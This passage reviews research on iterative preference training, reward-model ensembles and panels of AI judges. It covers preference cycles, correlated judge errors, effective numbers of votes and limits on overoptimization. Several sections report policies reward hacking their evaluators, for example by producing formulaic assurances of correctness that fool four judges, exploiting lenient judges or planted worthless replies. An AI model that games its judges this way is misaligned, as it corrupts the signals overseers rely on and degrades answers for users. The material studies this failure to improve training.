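Cycling does appear in small simulations. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) describes a game with three responses in which b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. Iterative DPO kept switching between policies that each gave one response almost every time, because whenever one response took over, new comparisons favoured the response that beat it. Two other popular methods also cycled. But the policy was just three probabilities, with no language model involved.

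Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, used human ratings of real responses. They took four responses to a prompt and compared each pair on a quality chosen at random for that pair. This produced 118 sets of preferences with cycles and 4,924 that were strongly transitive. Simulated training on the cyclic sets often oscillated, and did so more strongly when updates were larger.

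The evidence from trained language models is much less clear. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for up to 42 iterations, using a larger model to compare its responses. One method improved fastest at first, then fell behind the others as its answers grew longer. Another got worse after about 30 iterations, according to the same judge that supplied its training signal. A policy that kept winning votes while getting worse might produce results like these, but Liu and colleagues suspected convergence or overfitting and didn't report a cycle.

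Similar declines may have other causes. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports a drop in the third iteration and suggests that reusing the same prompts may have caused it. *S-SPPO* (2026) attributes the degeneration of self-play to judges that confidently pick a winner between two answers with practically the same meaning.

Munos and colleagues compared 14 summarization policies using a single AI judge and found one small cycle. A policy averaged over training beat one trained on a reward model 51.0% of the time, the reward-model policy beat a self-play policy 51.1% of the time, and the self-play policy beat the averaged one 51.2% of the time. Margins this small may well be noise, and a policy outside the cycle beat all 13 others.

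No published experiment appears to show a language model trained through a series of versions in which a majority of judges prefers each version to the one before, yet every judge rates the last version lower than the first.

### What blocks the chain

The simplest protection is to compare every new response with the same reference answer. If P is the reference, Q still wins, but R, S and T all lose. Any winner must score higher than P with at least two judges, so the policy can't end up worse for all three. But it can still ignore the third judge, since a response with scores of 5, 5 and 0 beats P.

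A policy trained to beat one fixed opponent can still lose to others. Munos and colleagues trained one policy only against the starting model. It beat that model 94% of the time but lost to every other trained policy, with their win rates against it ranging from 64% to 85%. The choice of reference model can also change how models rank. When Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the reference in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

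Most training methods also penalize the policy for drifting from its starting model, so it changes less at each step. Whether this prevents cycling depends on the size of the penalty and on whether the starting model remains the anchor, the model from which drift is measured. In the method that Chen and colleagues analyse, each round makes a response's probability proportional to its probability under the anchor times e^(β × win rate), where a larger β means a weaker penalty.

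One example is a cycle of three responses, each of which beats the next 70% of the time. If the anchor is fixed and all compared responses come from the latest policy, their formulas guarantee that training settles when β is below about 5.8 and predict lasting oscillation when β is above about 8.7. A win rate ten percentage points higher multiplies a response's probability by 1.8 when β is 5.8, and by 2.4 when β is 8.7. Drawing half of the compared responses from a fixed source doubles both limits.

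If the latest policy becomes the new anchor after every round, the oscillation persists however small β is. The penalty limits the length of each step but not how far the policy can move over many steps. A fixed anchor limits the total distance, but it keeps the policy from moving far toward better responses as well as worse ones.

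## What happens when models are trained against several evaluators at once?

In 2023, researchers began to train language models against several reward models at once, usually with better results than with a single one. Experiments with panels of AI judges in 2026 have been less encouraging. In some, the panel did no better than its best member, and in one, the model learned to fool a group of four evaluators. Nearly all of these experiments measured the finished model's quality. They rarely recorded which evaluators the model had learned to satisfy, so they test the predictions about targeting only indirectly.

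### Cautious rules for reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used Gao and colleagues' method of replacing human raters with a large reward model, in this case one with 7 billion parameters. They trained a group of five much smaller reward models, called an *ensemble*, on the large model's preference labels. The smaller models usually had 44 million parameters each. They then optimized a policy of 1.4 billion parameters against all five. The five models started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same data, so they differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments, the researchers deliberately made a quarter of the preference labels wrong, because human raters disagree about that often.

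They compared three rules: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance of the five scores, where λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. Suppose all five members give one response a 3, while another gets 2 from four members and 9 from the fifth. The second response wins by 3.4 to 3 under the mean, but loses by 2 to 3 under the minimum and by 2.6 to 3 under the variance penalty with λ = 0.1. The minimum protects against an overrated response as long as at least one member doesn't overrate it.

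For best-of-n, Coste and colleagues drew up to 12,500 candidates per prompt. With clean labels, all three rules finished up to about 30% ahead of the average single reward model, as measured by the large reward model. With noisy labels, they finished up to about 75% ahead, but adding candidates eventually lowered quality under the mean, though not under the minimum or the variance penalty.

The late decline in quality was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that changes the policy in small steps. The two cautious rules reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Combining them with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, with a weight of 0.01, prevented the decline without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent the decline,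 and the resulting policy was clearly worse.

### Ensembles trained on human preferences

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) judged cautious rules less favourably. They trained reward models on human preference data for two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and holding a helpful conversation. For the third, writing factually accurate news summaries, they trained the reward models on examples showing whether one text supports another.

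They also varied how much the ensemble's members had in common. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models from scratch and turned each into five reward models per task. This let them build an ensemble of five reward models from a single pretrained model, as Coste and colleagues had, or from five different ones.

The table shows results for Reddit summaries with the largest reward models. The policy wrote 64 summaries of each post, and the ensemble picked one. The figures show how often an even larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the starting policy.

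| Rule | Members share pretraining | Members pretrained separately |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

Every ensemble did better than a single reward model, which averaged 85.3%. Separate pretraining added between 1.5 and 2.7 percentage points. The choice of rule for combining scores made a difference of at most 1.7 points, and the simple mean did best overall. In the conversation task, the mean scored highest at all three sizes. More cautious rules did slightly better only in summarization with the smaller reward models. At the smallest size, with separate pretraining, the minimum scored 72.7% and the mean 72.1%.

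Cautious rules didn't reliably prevent reward hacking in reinforcement learning either. In the conversation task with the smallest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues halved the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, from 0.05 to 0.025. With a single reward model, the larger model's score fell from 1.03 to −0.35. With the mean of separately pretrained members, it fell only from 1.75 to 1.22. Subtracting the standard deviation from that mean led to a larger drop, from 1.70 to 0.64.

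No rule for combining the members' scores could correct errors that all the members shared. Reddit summaries copied longer passages from the original post and doubled in length during training, although the summaries that people preferred were only slightly longer than those they rejected. In the factual-accuracy task, where a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Each member rewarded these changes, so the ensemble did too.

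Eisenstein and colleagues point out a problem with using the minimum or the median of several reward models' scores. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only how much better one answer is than another to the same prompt, so it could add 5 to all its scores for that prompt and fit the data equally well. The extra 5 doesn't affect which answer has the highest mean, but a reward model with inflated scores would almost never supply the minimum, so it would have almost no influence on the policy's training. To avoid this, they added a term to the training of each reward model that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

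### Why the two studies disagree

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute their more negative conclusions to having used human data and analyzed real reward hacks. Human preferences contain consistent leanings, such as a mild taste for longer summaries, which every reward model can learn and exaggerate. Randomly flipped labels have no such pattern, so they probably lead each reward model to make different mistakes, the kind that taking the lowest score can correct.

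The results also depend on how quality is measured. Coste and colleagues measured it with the large reward model, so a bias that this model shared with the small ones counted as quality. Eisenstein and colleagues had a similar problem because their larger reward model was trained on the same data as the ensembles. They therefore also checked with a language model that had never seen the preference data, and found more reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

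The amount of optimization differed as well. Choosing the best of 64 responses moves the output a KL divergence of at most 3.2 from the original policy, compared with 8.4 for the best of 12,500. The larger pool is much more likely to contain a response that a single member badly overrates. Most of the reward models Coste and colleagues used were also smaller than any that Eisenstein and colleagues tested. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that caution had a slight advantage with small reward models.

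So the results are less contradictory than they look. A cautious rule seems to help when members make different mistakes and the policy has had many chances to find them. It helps little when the members share a bias. (How much a panel can gain when its members' errors are correlated is a separate question.)

### Four evaluators and a late collapse

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on grade-school mathematics without using the correct answers. An evaluator read each solution along with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". At first, the model acted as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, close to what training on the correct answers achieved.

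When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic assurances of correctness with little connection to the problem.

Rentschler and Roberts then added three evaluators from other model families, kept their weights fixed, and averaged the logarithms of the probabilities that the four evaluators gave to "Yes". This rule is much stricter than an ordinary average. Suppose three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for one solution and the fourth gives it 0.01, while all four give it 0.5 for a second solution. The first solution has the higher ordinary average, 0.745. But averaging logarithms ranks solutions by their geometric mean, which is only 0.31 for the first and 0.5 for the second. If an evaluator currently gives "Yes" a probability of p, a small increase in p raises the score by 1/(4p) times that increase,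 which is 5 times the increase at p = 0.05 and about 0.4 times at p = 0.6. The policy therefore has the most to gain from raising the lowest of the four probabilities, much as it does under unanimity.

The reward rose more smoothly with four evaluators, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Rentschler and Roberts report that the policy again found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed. Under this rule, one strong objection lowers the reward so much that high scores from the other evaluators are unlikely to have made up for it. A weakness shared by the evaluators is a more plausible explanation, but confirming it would require a record of each evaluator's scores.

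Giving the evaluator some of the correct answers helped far more than adding evaluators. Rentschler and Roberts returned to self-evaluation, but put the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for a fraction of the training questions. Accuracy remained stable when they did this for 10% of questions and declined slightly when they did it for only 1%.

### Ignoring responses that divide the judges

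A plain average of a good judge's ratings and a weaker judge's can also produce a worse policy than the good judge alone. Liu and colleagues, whose comparison of five judges on medical questions appeared earlier, trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy on the average rating of two of them, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and DeepSeek-V3.1. The resulting policy scored 0.307 on HealthBench, compared with 0.296 when trained with Gemini alone and 0.338 when trained with DeepSeek alone.

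Liu and colleagues improved on this by ignoring responses on which the judges strongly disagreed. If the two ratings differ by more than 30% of the scale, the method replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its GRPO group. This gives the response a normalized reward of zero, so training makes it neither more nor less likely. The method replaced the rewards of about 5% of responses and raised the policy's score to 0.347.

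One disagreement between judges in a related run shows what the filter can catch. The question was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say no, but the response argued that overriding her refusal could be justified. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99 and a DeepSeek judge gave it 1.96. With averaging, it would score 3.48 and beat a response that both judges rated 3, but with the filter, a response that fools only GPT-4o-mini gets no reward.

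However, Liu and colleagues warn that the filter may exclude exactly those cases in which one judge correctly notices a safety problem that the others miss. Suppose the other responses in the bone-marrow answer's group average 4. Under the plain mean, training would make that answer less likely because its average is lower, but the filter removes this penalty.

The improvement also depended heavily on the threshold. On a subset of 1,000 questions, the score without filtering was 0.314. With filtering, it was 0.251 at a threshold of 15% of the scale, 0.301 at 25%, 0.330 at 30% and 0.273 at 35%, so only the 30% threshold helped. At 15%, the strictest setting, the trained policy scored below the untrained model's 0.266. Since neighbouring thresholds gave such different results, some of the gain at 30% may be luck.

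Another concern is that GPT-4o-mini, which graded the finished policies, had also been a training judge in some runs. Liu and colleagues therefore had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different family, grade the same answers.

| Training reward | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek alone | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 | 0.308 |
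| Average of Gemini and DeepSeek, with filter | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| Weighted average of DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, with filter | 0.364 | 0.355 |

Under the new grader, the policy trained on the filtered average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores fell below the one trained on DeepSeek's scores alone. The policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores dropped the most, which suggests that it had partly learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini in particular rates highly.

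The pair in the last row stayed in first place because it combined weighting with filtering. Its weighting rule uses the probabilities that each judge assigns to the five possible ratings. It averages the two expected ratings but gives less weight to a judge whose probabilities are widely spread. Without the filter, this rule scored 0.330, below either judge alone. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the whole reward and DeepSeek only helped to filter, the score was 0.342, barely above GPT-4o-mini alone.

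The advantage was much smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers. The weighted and filtered pair scored 41.2%, compared with 40.6% for the best single judge, and the difference was not statistically significant across five training runs.

### One judge against five

In *EvoLM*, training with a single judge produced a better model than training with five judges, whichever of five rules was used to combine their verdicts. The model, which has 8 billion parameters, learns both to answer questions and to write a rubric for each question, and a small fixed judge uses the rubrics to score the answers. With one judge of 1.7 billion parameters, the trained model averaged 69.3% on 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, code, general knowledge and open-ended writing. The five-judge panel consisted of that judge and four others with between 1 and 4 billion parameters.

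| Rule for the five judges | Average on 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Share of votes, minus a penalty for disagreement | 67.7% |
| Average score | 67.3% |
| Average margin between two answers | 66.4% |
| Average margin, plus a bonus for agreement | 66.2% |
| Majority vote | 66.2% |

(The two margin rules also reward rubrics for having a valid format.)

*EvoLM* suggests that the judges use the scoring scale differently. If so, the judge whose scores vary most has the most influence on the average, as with GRPO on summed rewards, even if another judge is more reliable. A majority vote avoids this problem but tied for last place.

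The result is weaker evidence against panels than it seems. Four benchmarks, two of them in coding, account for nearly all of the gap between the single judge and the majority vote. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge also happened to be the best single judge. Policies trained with a single judge of another size, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, averaged between 66.5% and 69.0%, which overlaps the panels' range.

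The experiment also says little about whether a policy can exploit a majority vote. In the three rules for which *EvoLM* gives formulas, the judges' combined verdicts train the rubric writer, which earns a reward when its rubric helps the judges tell a better answer from a worse one. The panel therefore affects the policy only through the rubrics. (Combining the criteria within a rubric raises further problems of its own.)

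Using a panel sometimes produced rubrics that worked better for judges outside it. On JudgeBench, a test of AI judges, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge picked the better of two answers 40.2% of the time with rubrics from the single-judge version and 46.2% of the time with rubrics from the rule that penalizes disagreement. But rubrics from the two margin rules lowered its accuracy to 38.0% and 31.1%.

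### Are weaker judges exploited sooner?

The predictions about targeting assume that some judges are easier to fool than others. Experiments with one judge at a time can test this more cleanly than experiments with panels. Wang, whose mathematics experiments were discussed earlier, trained policies against judges from several model families. The table gives the results for the smaller policy, which has 0.5 billion parameters. The second column shows how often the judge initially scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The last two columns describe the wrong answers that the judge would originally have rejected.

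| Judge | Correct answer scored higher | Training steps until 30% got through | Share that got through in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 74% | 14 | 98% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 84% | 17 | 82% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 89% | 49 | 37% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 76% | 19 | 83% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 84% | 23 | 67% |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 76% | 13 | 99% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 83% | 17 | 85% |

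Within each family, the larger judge took longer to fool and ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. The pattern is less consistent across families. The 3-billion-parameter Llama judge was worse than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, yet it took slightly longer to fool.

Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, judges that discriminated better at the start were exploited less in the end. The rank correlation was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. For timing, the correlation was 0.51, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.92, so the data are compatible with no relationship. Wang's evidence therefore supports the claim that weaker judges are exploited more thoroughly, but it doesn't establish that they are exploited sooner, although that is plausible.

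Wang also asked whether a judge's lead over the policy matters more than its own ability. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a bigger lead over the smaller policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, but it was accepting half of the initially rejected wrong answers 3.5 times sooner than the 7-billion-parameter judge. This suggests that the judge's own ability matters more, although 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations.

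### What predicts the flaw a policy finds

A judge's overall ability is a poor predictor of which of its flaws a policy will exploit. Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 kinds of worthless reply to mathematics problems, each of which at least some judges accepted. Their policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced such replies on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so they mixed small amounts of each kind into its initial training data. They then trained it with GRPO against one of seven judges in each of 33 runs, and added three runs without the planted replies.

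Before each run, the researchers measured how often the policy produced each kind of reply and how often the judge accepted it. The product of the two, which they call *exposure*, predicts how often the flaw will be rewarded at first. In 12 of the runs, the policy went on to exploit a flaw. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 and the one the policy produced most often in only 2.

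Lyu and colleagues then ran six tests, each with just two planted flaws, chosen so that the policy produced one more often and the judge accepted the other more often. In two tests, the policy produced one flaw about three quarters as often as the other, but the judge accepted it three times as often. Its exposure was therefore about 2.3 times as high, and the policy exploited it first. In the other four, the more common flaw had the higher exposure, and the policy exploited it first. Across the main experiments, the time the policy took to exploit a flaw was roughly inversely proportional to the flaw's exposure.

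In three of those four tests, the flaw that the judge accepted more often later replaced the one that was more common at first. Once most replies in a GRPO group have the same flaw, the group's average reward approaches that flaw's acceptance rate, and only replies with a better chance of acceptance can become more common relative to it. With a panel, a policy might similarly start with a trick it already produces often and later switch to one that satisfies the aggregation rule more reliably.

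Here, a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a misleading guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was right about 97.9% of the time, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model that judge was built from was right only 93.3% of the time, but the policy exploited it in just one of three runs. This seems to conflict with Wang's finding that better judges are exploited less. The findings probably differ because Wang's policies fooled their judges with fluent solutions containing ordinary mistakes, which an accuracy test covers, while Lyu and colleagues studied worthless replies, which seldom appear in such a test. *EvoLM* reports a similar mismatch for a conventional reward model used as a comparison. That model scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, which tests how well evaluators recognize the better answer, but the policy trained on it averaged only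 59.7% on the 12 benchmarks.

The difficulty of the problems also mattered. No policy exploited a flaw on the easy ones. On hard problems, where a worthless reply may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, the normalized reward for an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large. A strict panel rule could have a similar effect. Far fewer exploits would pass, but each one that did would be reinforced more strongly because fewer responses in its group would be accepted.

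### Do policies target the weak judges or the swing judges?

Testing for targeting directly would require training the same policy under a mean, a majority vote and unanimity, and recording how often each judge accepts bad answers during training. The panel experiments described here don't make this comparison, so the evidence about targeting is indirect.

Some of the evidence comes from disagreement within ensembles. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy with PPO on noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold if the policy was trained on their mean score, but only by about 20% if variance was penalized. They take this as a hint that a policy trained on the mean exploits whichever members overrate its responses. That is plausible, but penalizing variance keeps it low almost by definition, and variance would also grow if one member began to underrate good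 responses.

For the conversation task, Eisenstein and colleagues trained one policy on the mean of five separately pretrained reward models and others on each reward model alone. Three of the policies trained on a single reward model came to format about half of their answers as lists, as did the policy trained on the mean. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. The policy trained on the mean may have learned this from the reward models that favoured lists most, but Eisenstein and colleagues say that all five favoured them, so a shared bias would also explain the result.

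Liu and colleagues come closest to reporting how individual judges rated responses. They examined 25,600 training responses from four runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a DeepSeek judge. The filter set aside about a quarter of them because the judges disagreed. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases, so it was consistently more lenient. Under a plain average, this leniency would have raised the scores of many responses that the stricter judge rated poorly. But the judges may have differed in strictness before training began, and a single total for all four runs doesn't show whether the policy learned to widen the gap.

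A policy can target one judge only if it is also possible to fool that judge without fooling the rest. Wang tested this by showing a Llama judge some wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge were barely more likely than usual to fool the Llama judge, but the success of those that had fooled the larger Qwen judges partly carried over. If this holds more generally, fooling a weak judge may win little more than that judge's vote, whereas a trick that works on a strong judge may win several votes. However, Wang only rescored existing answers and did not train a policy against both judges at once.

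We can also define exposure for a panel, which suggests what a direct test might find. Suppose a policy produces flaw X in 2% of its responses, and three judges independently accept it with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The policy produces flaw Y in only 1% of its responses, but each judge accepts it with a probability of 0.5.

| Rule | Reward from X per 1,000 responses | Reward from Y per 1,000 responses | Flaw likely to spread first |
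|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.3 | 5.0 | X |
| Majority vote | 3.4 | 5.0 | Y |
| Unanimity | 0.2 | 1.3 | Y |

Under the mean, the policy would probably first exploit the flaw that fools the one lenient judge. Under the other two rules, it would start with the flaw that has a moderate chance of fooling each judge. If the lenient judge were the first to accept more bad answers under all three rules, that would suggest that how easily a judge is fooled matters more than the rule. If the first judge to do so differed between rules, the policy would be responding to the incentives that each rule creates. Developers who train against panels could collect this evidence with little extra work by saving each judge's verdicts and independently checking a sample of the answers.

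## How much does a panel help when its members share errors?

A panel whose members share errors usually helps much less than its size suggests. Nine judges that often make the same mistakes can help about as much as two that err independently, and adding more judges of the same kind barely helps. Changing how the scores are combined doesn't remove shared errors, and these errors do more damage as a policy tries more responses.

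### From nine judges to two votes

Suppose J judges score a response, and each score is the response's true quality plus an error. The errors average zero, each has variance σ², and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ. The judges always make the same error if ρ is 1, and their errors are unrelated if ρ is 0.

The variance of the summed errors is J individual variances plus J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by J² gives the variance of the panel's average error:

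σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

If the judges' errors were unrelated, the variance of the panel's average would be σ²/J. The correlated panel is therefore as noisy as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges, a number called its *effective number of votes*. As J grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 no panel is more accurate than two independent judges. The formula comes from survey statistics, where it accounts for the fact that a pollster learns less from ten members of one household than from ten strangers.

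*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Panels of five of these judges were worth 1.96 votes on average, and a panel with the same average correlation would approach a limit of about 2.56 votes as more judges were added.

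All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one pair. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% with independent errors.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges made the same kinds of mistakes but independently, the majority was correct about 94% of the time. Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating each one's typical mistakes. Across four datasets, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and its simulated accuracy. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority on another.

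Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings, since 36 of the 51 pairs were in the third of the sample that people disagreed about most. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of them, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

Choosing judges from different companies helped less than one might expect. The three most correlated pairs of judges all consisted of models from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

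Newer judges still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to pick the better of two responses. Three strong models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors were more correlated than those of ten small open models. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels e-commerce data, used 21 combinations of model and prompt.

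| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Limit with endlessly many such judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three strong models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel beat each of its members, so a panel can be useful even when its effective number is low.

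### What the effective number leaves out

A panel with more effective votes can be less accurate, because the effective number measures only how much averaging reduces noise. When Hossain and colleagues combined six strong judges with five weak ones, the panel had 3.83 effective votes and its majority was right on 91.5% of pairs. The three strong judges in the table had only 1.41 effective votes, but their majority was right on 93.3%.

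It also leaves out how the errors are arranged. Suppose each of three judges accepts 20% of bad answers, and each pair of judges accepts the same 8%. The correlation is then 0.25 and the panel is worth two votes. But these figures are compatible with very different panels:

| Pattern of errors | Bad answers a majority accepts | Bad answers all three accept |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges often err together, but never all three | 24% | 0% |
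| Whenever two judges err, so does the third | 8% | 8% |

Requiring unanimity protects completely against the first pattern but works no better than a majority vote against the second. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) states the general result that, for three or more models, individual error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models fail together. That rate matters because no vote among the models' answers can be right when every answer is wrong.

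Chen measured how often 67 models all failed on the same problem, though these models were solving problems, not judging answers. On a mathematics benchmark, all 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted only 2.3%. The question format also mattered. On a set of science questions, no multiple-choice question was missed by every model, but when the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 of 79. The counts of 17 and 10 are small, so the exact rates are uncertain.

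The effective number can rise even as a panel gets worse. Hossain and colleagues kept their ten judges' votes fixed and reversed the correct label on 20% of the pairs. They chose pairs where judges biased by the order of the responses had strongly backed the response originally marked as worse. The majority was then wrong on almost all of these pairs, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. This artificial test doesn't show how often this happens naturally.

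### Why agreement is weak evidence

Afrin and Shihab analyse numerical scores and ask what happens when a policy searches for high ones. Their first step is to split each judge's error into a shared part, c, which is the same for every judge, and an individual part, uⱼ. If the parts are independent, the average error of J judges has variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Averaging shrinks only the second term. Now measure the panel's disagreement as the average squared distance between each judge's score and the panel's mean. If the judges have no constant biases of their own on the prompt, its expected value is

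((J − 1)/J) × Var(u)

The shared part is missing from this formula, because raising every score by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged. With five judges, this can make the worse panel look better:

| Panel of five | Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of average error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Mostly individual errors | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

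The first panel's judges agree much more closely, but the variance of its average error is three times as large. A developer who discarded the responses that judges disagreed on would remove many harmless disagreements and keep the shared mistakes.

The proof mentioned earlier shows that no calculation on the scores alone can recover the shared part of the judges' errors, even if those errors are known to average zero over all responses. Suppose three judges give one response 8, 8 and 7, and another 5, 4 and 5. Their errors may be small, in which case the first response is better. But their average may also be 3 points too high for the first response and 3 points too low for the second, in which case the second is better. Those two errors cancel, so the average error is the same in both cases. Any method that works from the scores alone must therefore add an assumption about how errors behave.

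Search can exploit only errors that differ between responses to the same prompt. If every judge overrates all the responses to a certain prompt by 2 points, the ranking of those responses doesn't change, so this shared error is harmless.

### More search finds larger errors

When a developer draws K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score, each draw is another chance to find a large error in the response's favour. Afrin and Shihab prove an upper limit on this effect, assuming that large errors in the panel's average score are no more common than under a bell curve with the same variance, v. Apart from any bias that is the same for every response to the prompt, the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where log is the natural logarithm. The loss in quality compared with the best of the K responses is at most twice that.

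Suppose the errors of a single judge have a standard deviation of 1. If we borrow Kohli's correlation for illustration, the limits on overstatement are:

| Panel | K = 32 | K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| Nine judges, correlation 0.391 | 1.78 | 2.52 |
| Endlessly many judges, correlation 0.391 | 1.65 | 2.33 |
| Nine independent judges | 0.88 | 1.24 |

Nine correlated judges lower the limit by about a third, and adding any number of further judges lowers it only slightly more. Generating more candidate responses can cancel this benefit. The limit is proportional to the square root of v × log K, so the nine-judge panel with about 1,900 responses has the same limit as one judge with 32. The limit rises slowly as responses are added, but generating them is often easier than finding new judges with different weaknesses.

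These figures are upper limits, and the typical overstatement is lower. In simulations with bell-curve errors, it never exceeded 56% of the limit. The limit also covers a search that learns from earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given everything the search has learned. Training can easily break this condition. Once a policy has learned a trick that impresses the judges, its next response is likely to be overrated, so the theorem no longer guarantees the limit. This is roughly what happened in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, where accuracy collapsed while the reward from four evaluators kept rising.

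### Six rules on the same problems

Afrin and Shihab also compared six rules for using five reward models on 320 grade-school mathematics problems. A small language model with 360 million parameters wrote up to 32 solutions to each problem, and each rule picked one. The researchers used 120 problems to fit the rules, 80 to estimate error variance, and the other 120 for the test.

| Rule | Correct solutions chosen, out of 120 |
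|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| CARE, which estimates hidden causes of shared error | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights chosen to minimize the variance of the average error | 13 |

No rule was clearly better than the mean. Their scores differed by only a few problems, well within the range of chance. At least one of the 32 solutions was correct on 44 of the test problems, so a perfect selector would have scored 44, far more than any of the rules did.

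The panel did reduce score inflation. If a correct solution counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the best single reward model overrated the solutions it chose by 0.10 more than the mean of the five did. Taking the minimum score or penalizing disagreement also inflated scores more than taking the mean did, although both methods were designed to be cautious. The full panel chose correct solutions 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single reward model did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

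This is modest evidence that panels help, but almost no evidence about which rule is best. Only 3% of the generator's solutions were correct, which left few chances to test whether each rule could find them. A stronger generator, more problems and a policy trained against each rule might reveal differences between the rules.

### A more hopeful theorem

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) contains a theorem that seems to show a larger benefit from adding members. It covers a policy trained on the average of n reward models, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. As n grows, the policy's true quality approaches that of a policy trained on the true reward, with no ceiling at two or three votes. The gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so four times as many reward models would halve the guaranteed maximum gap.

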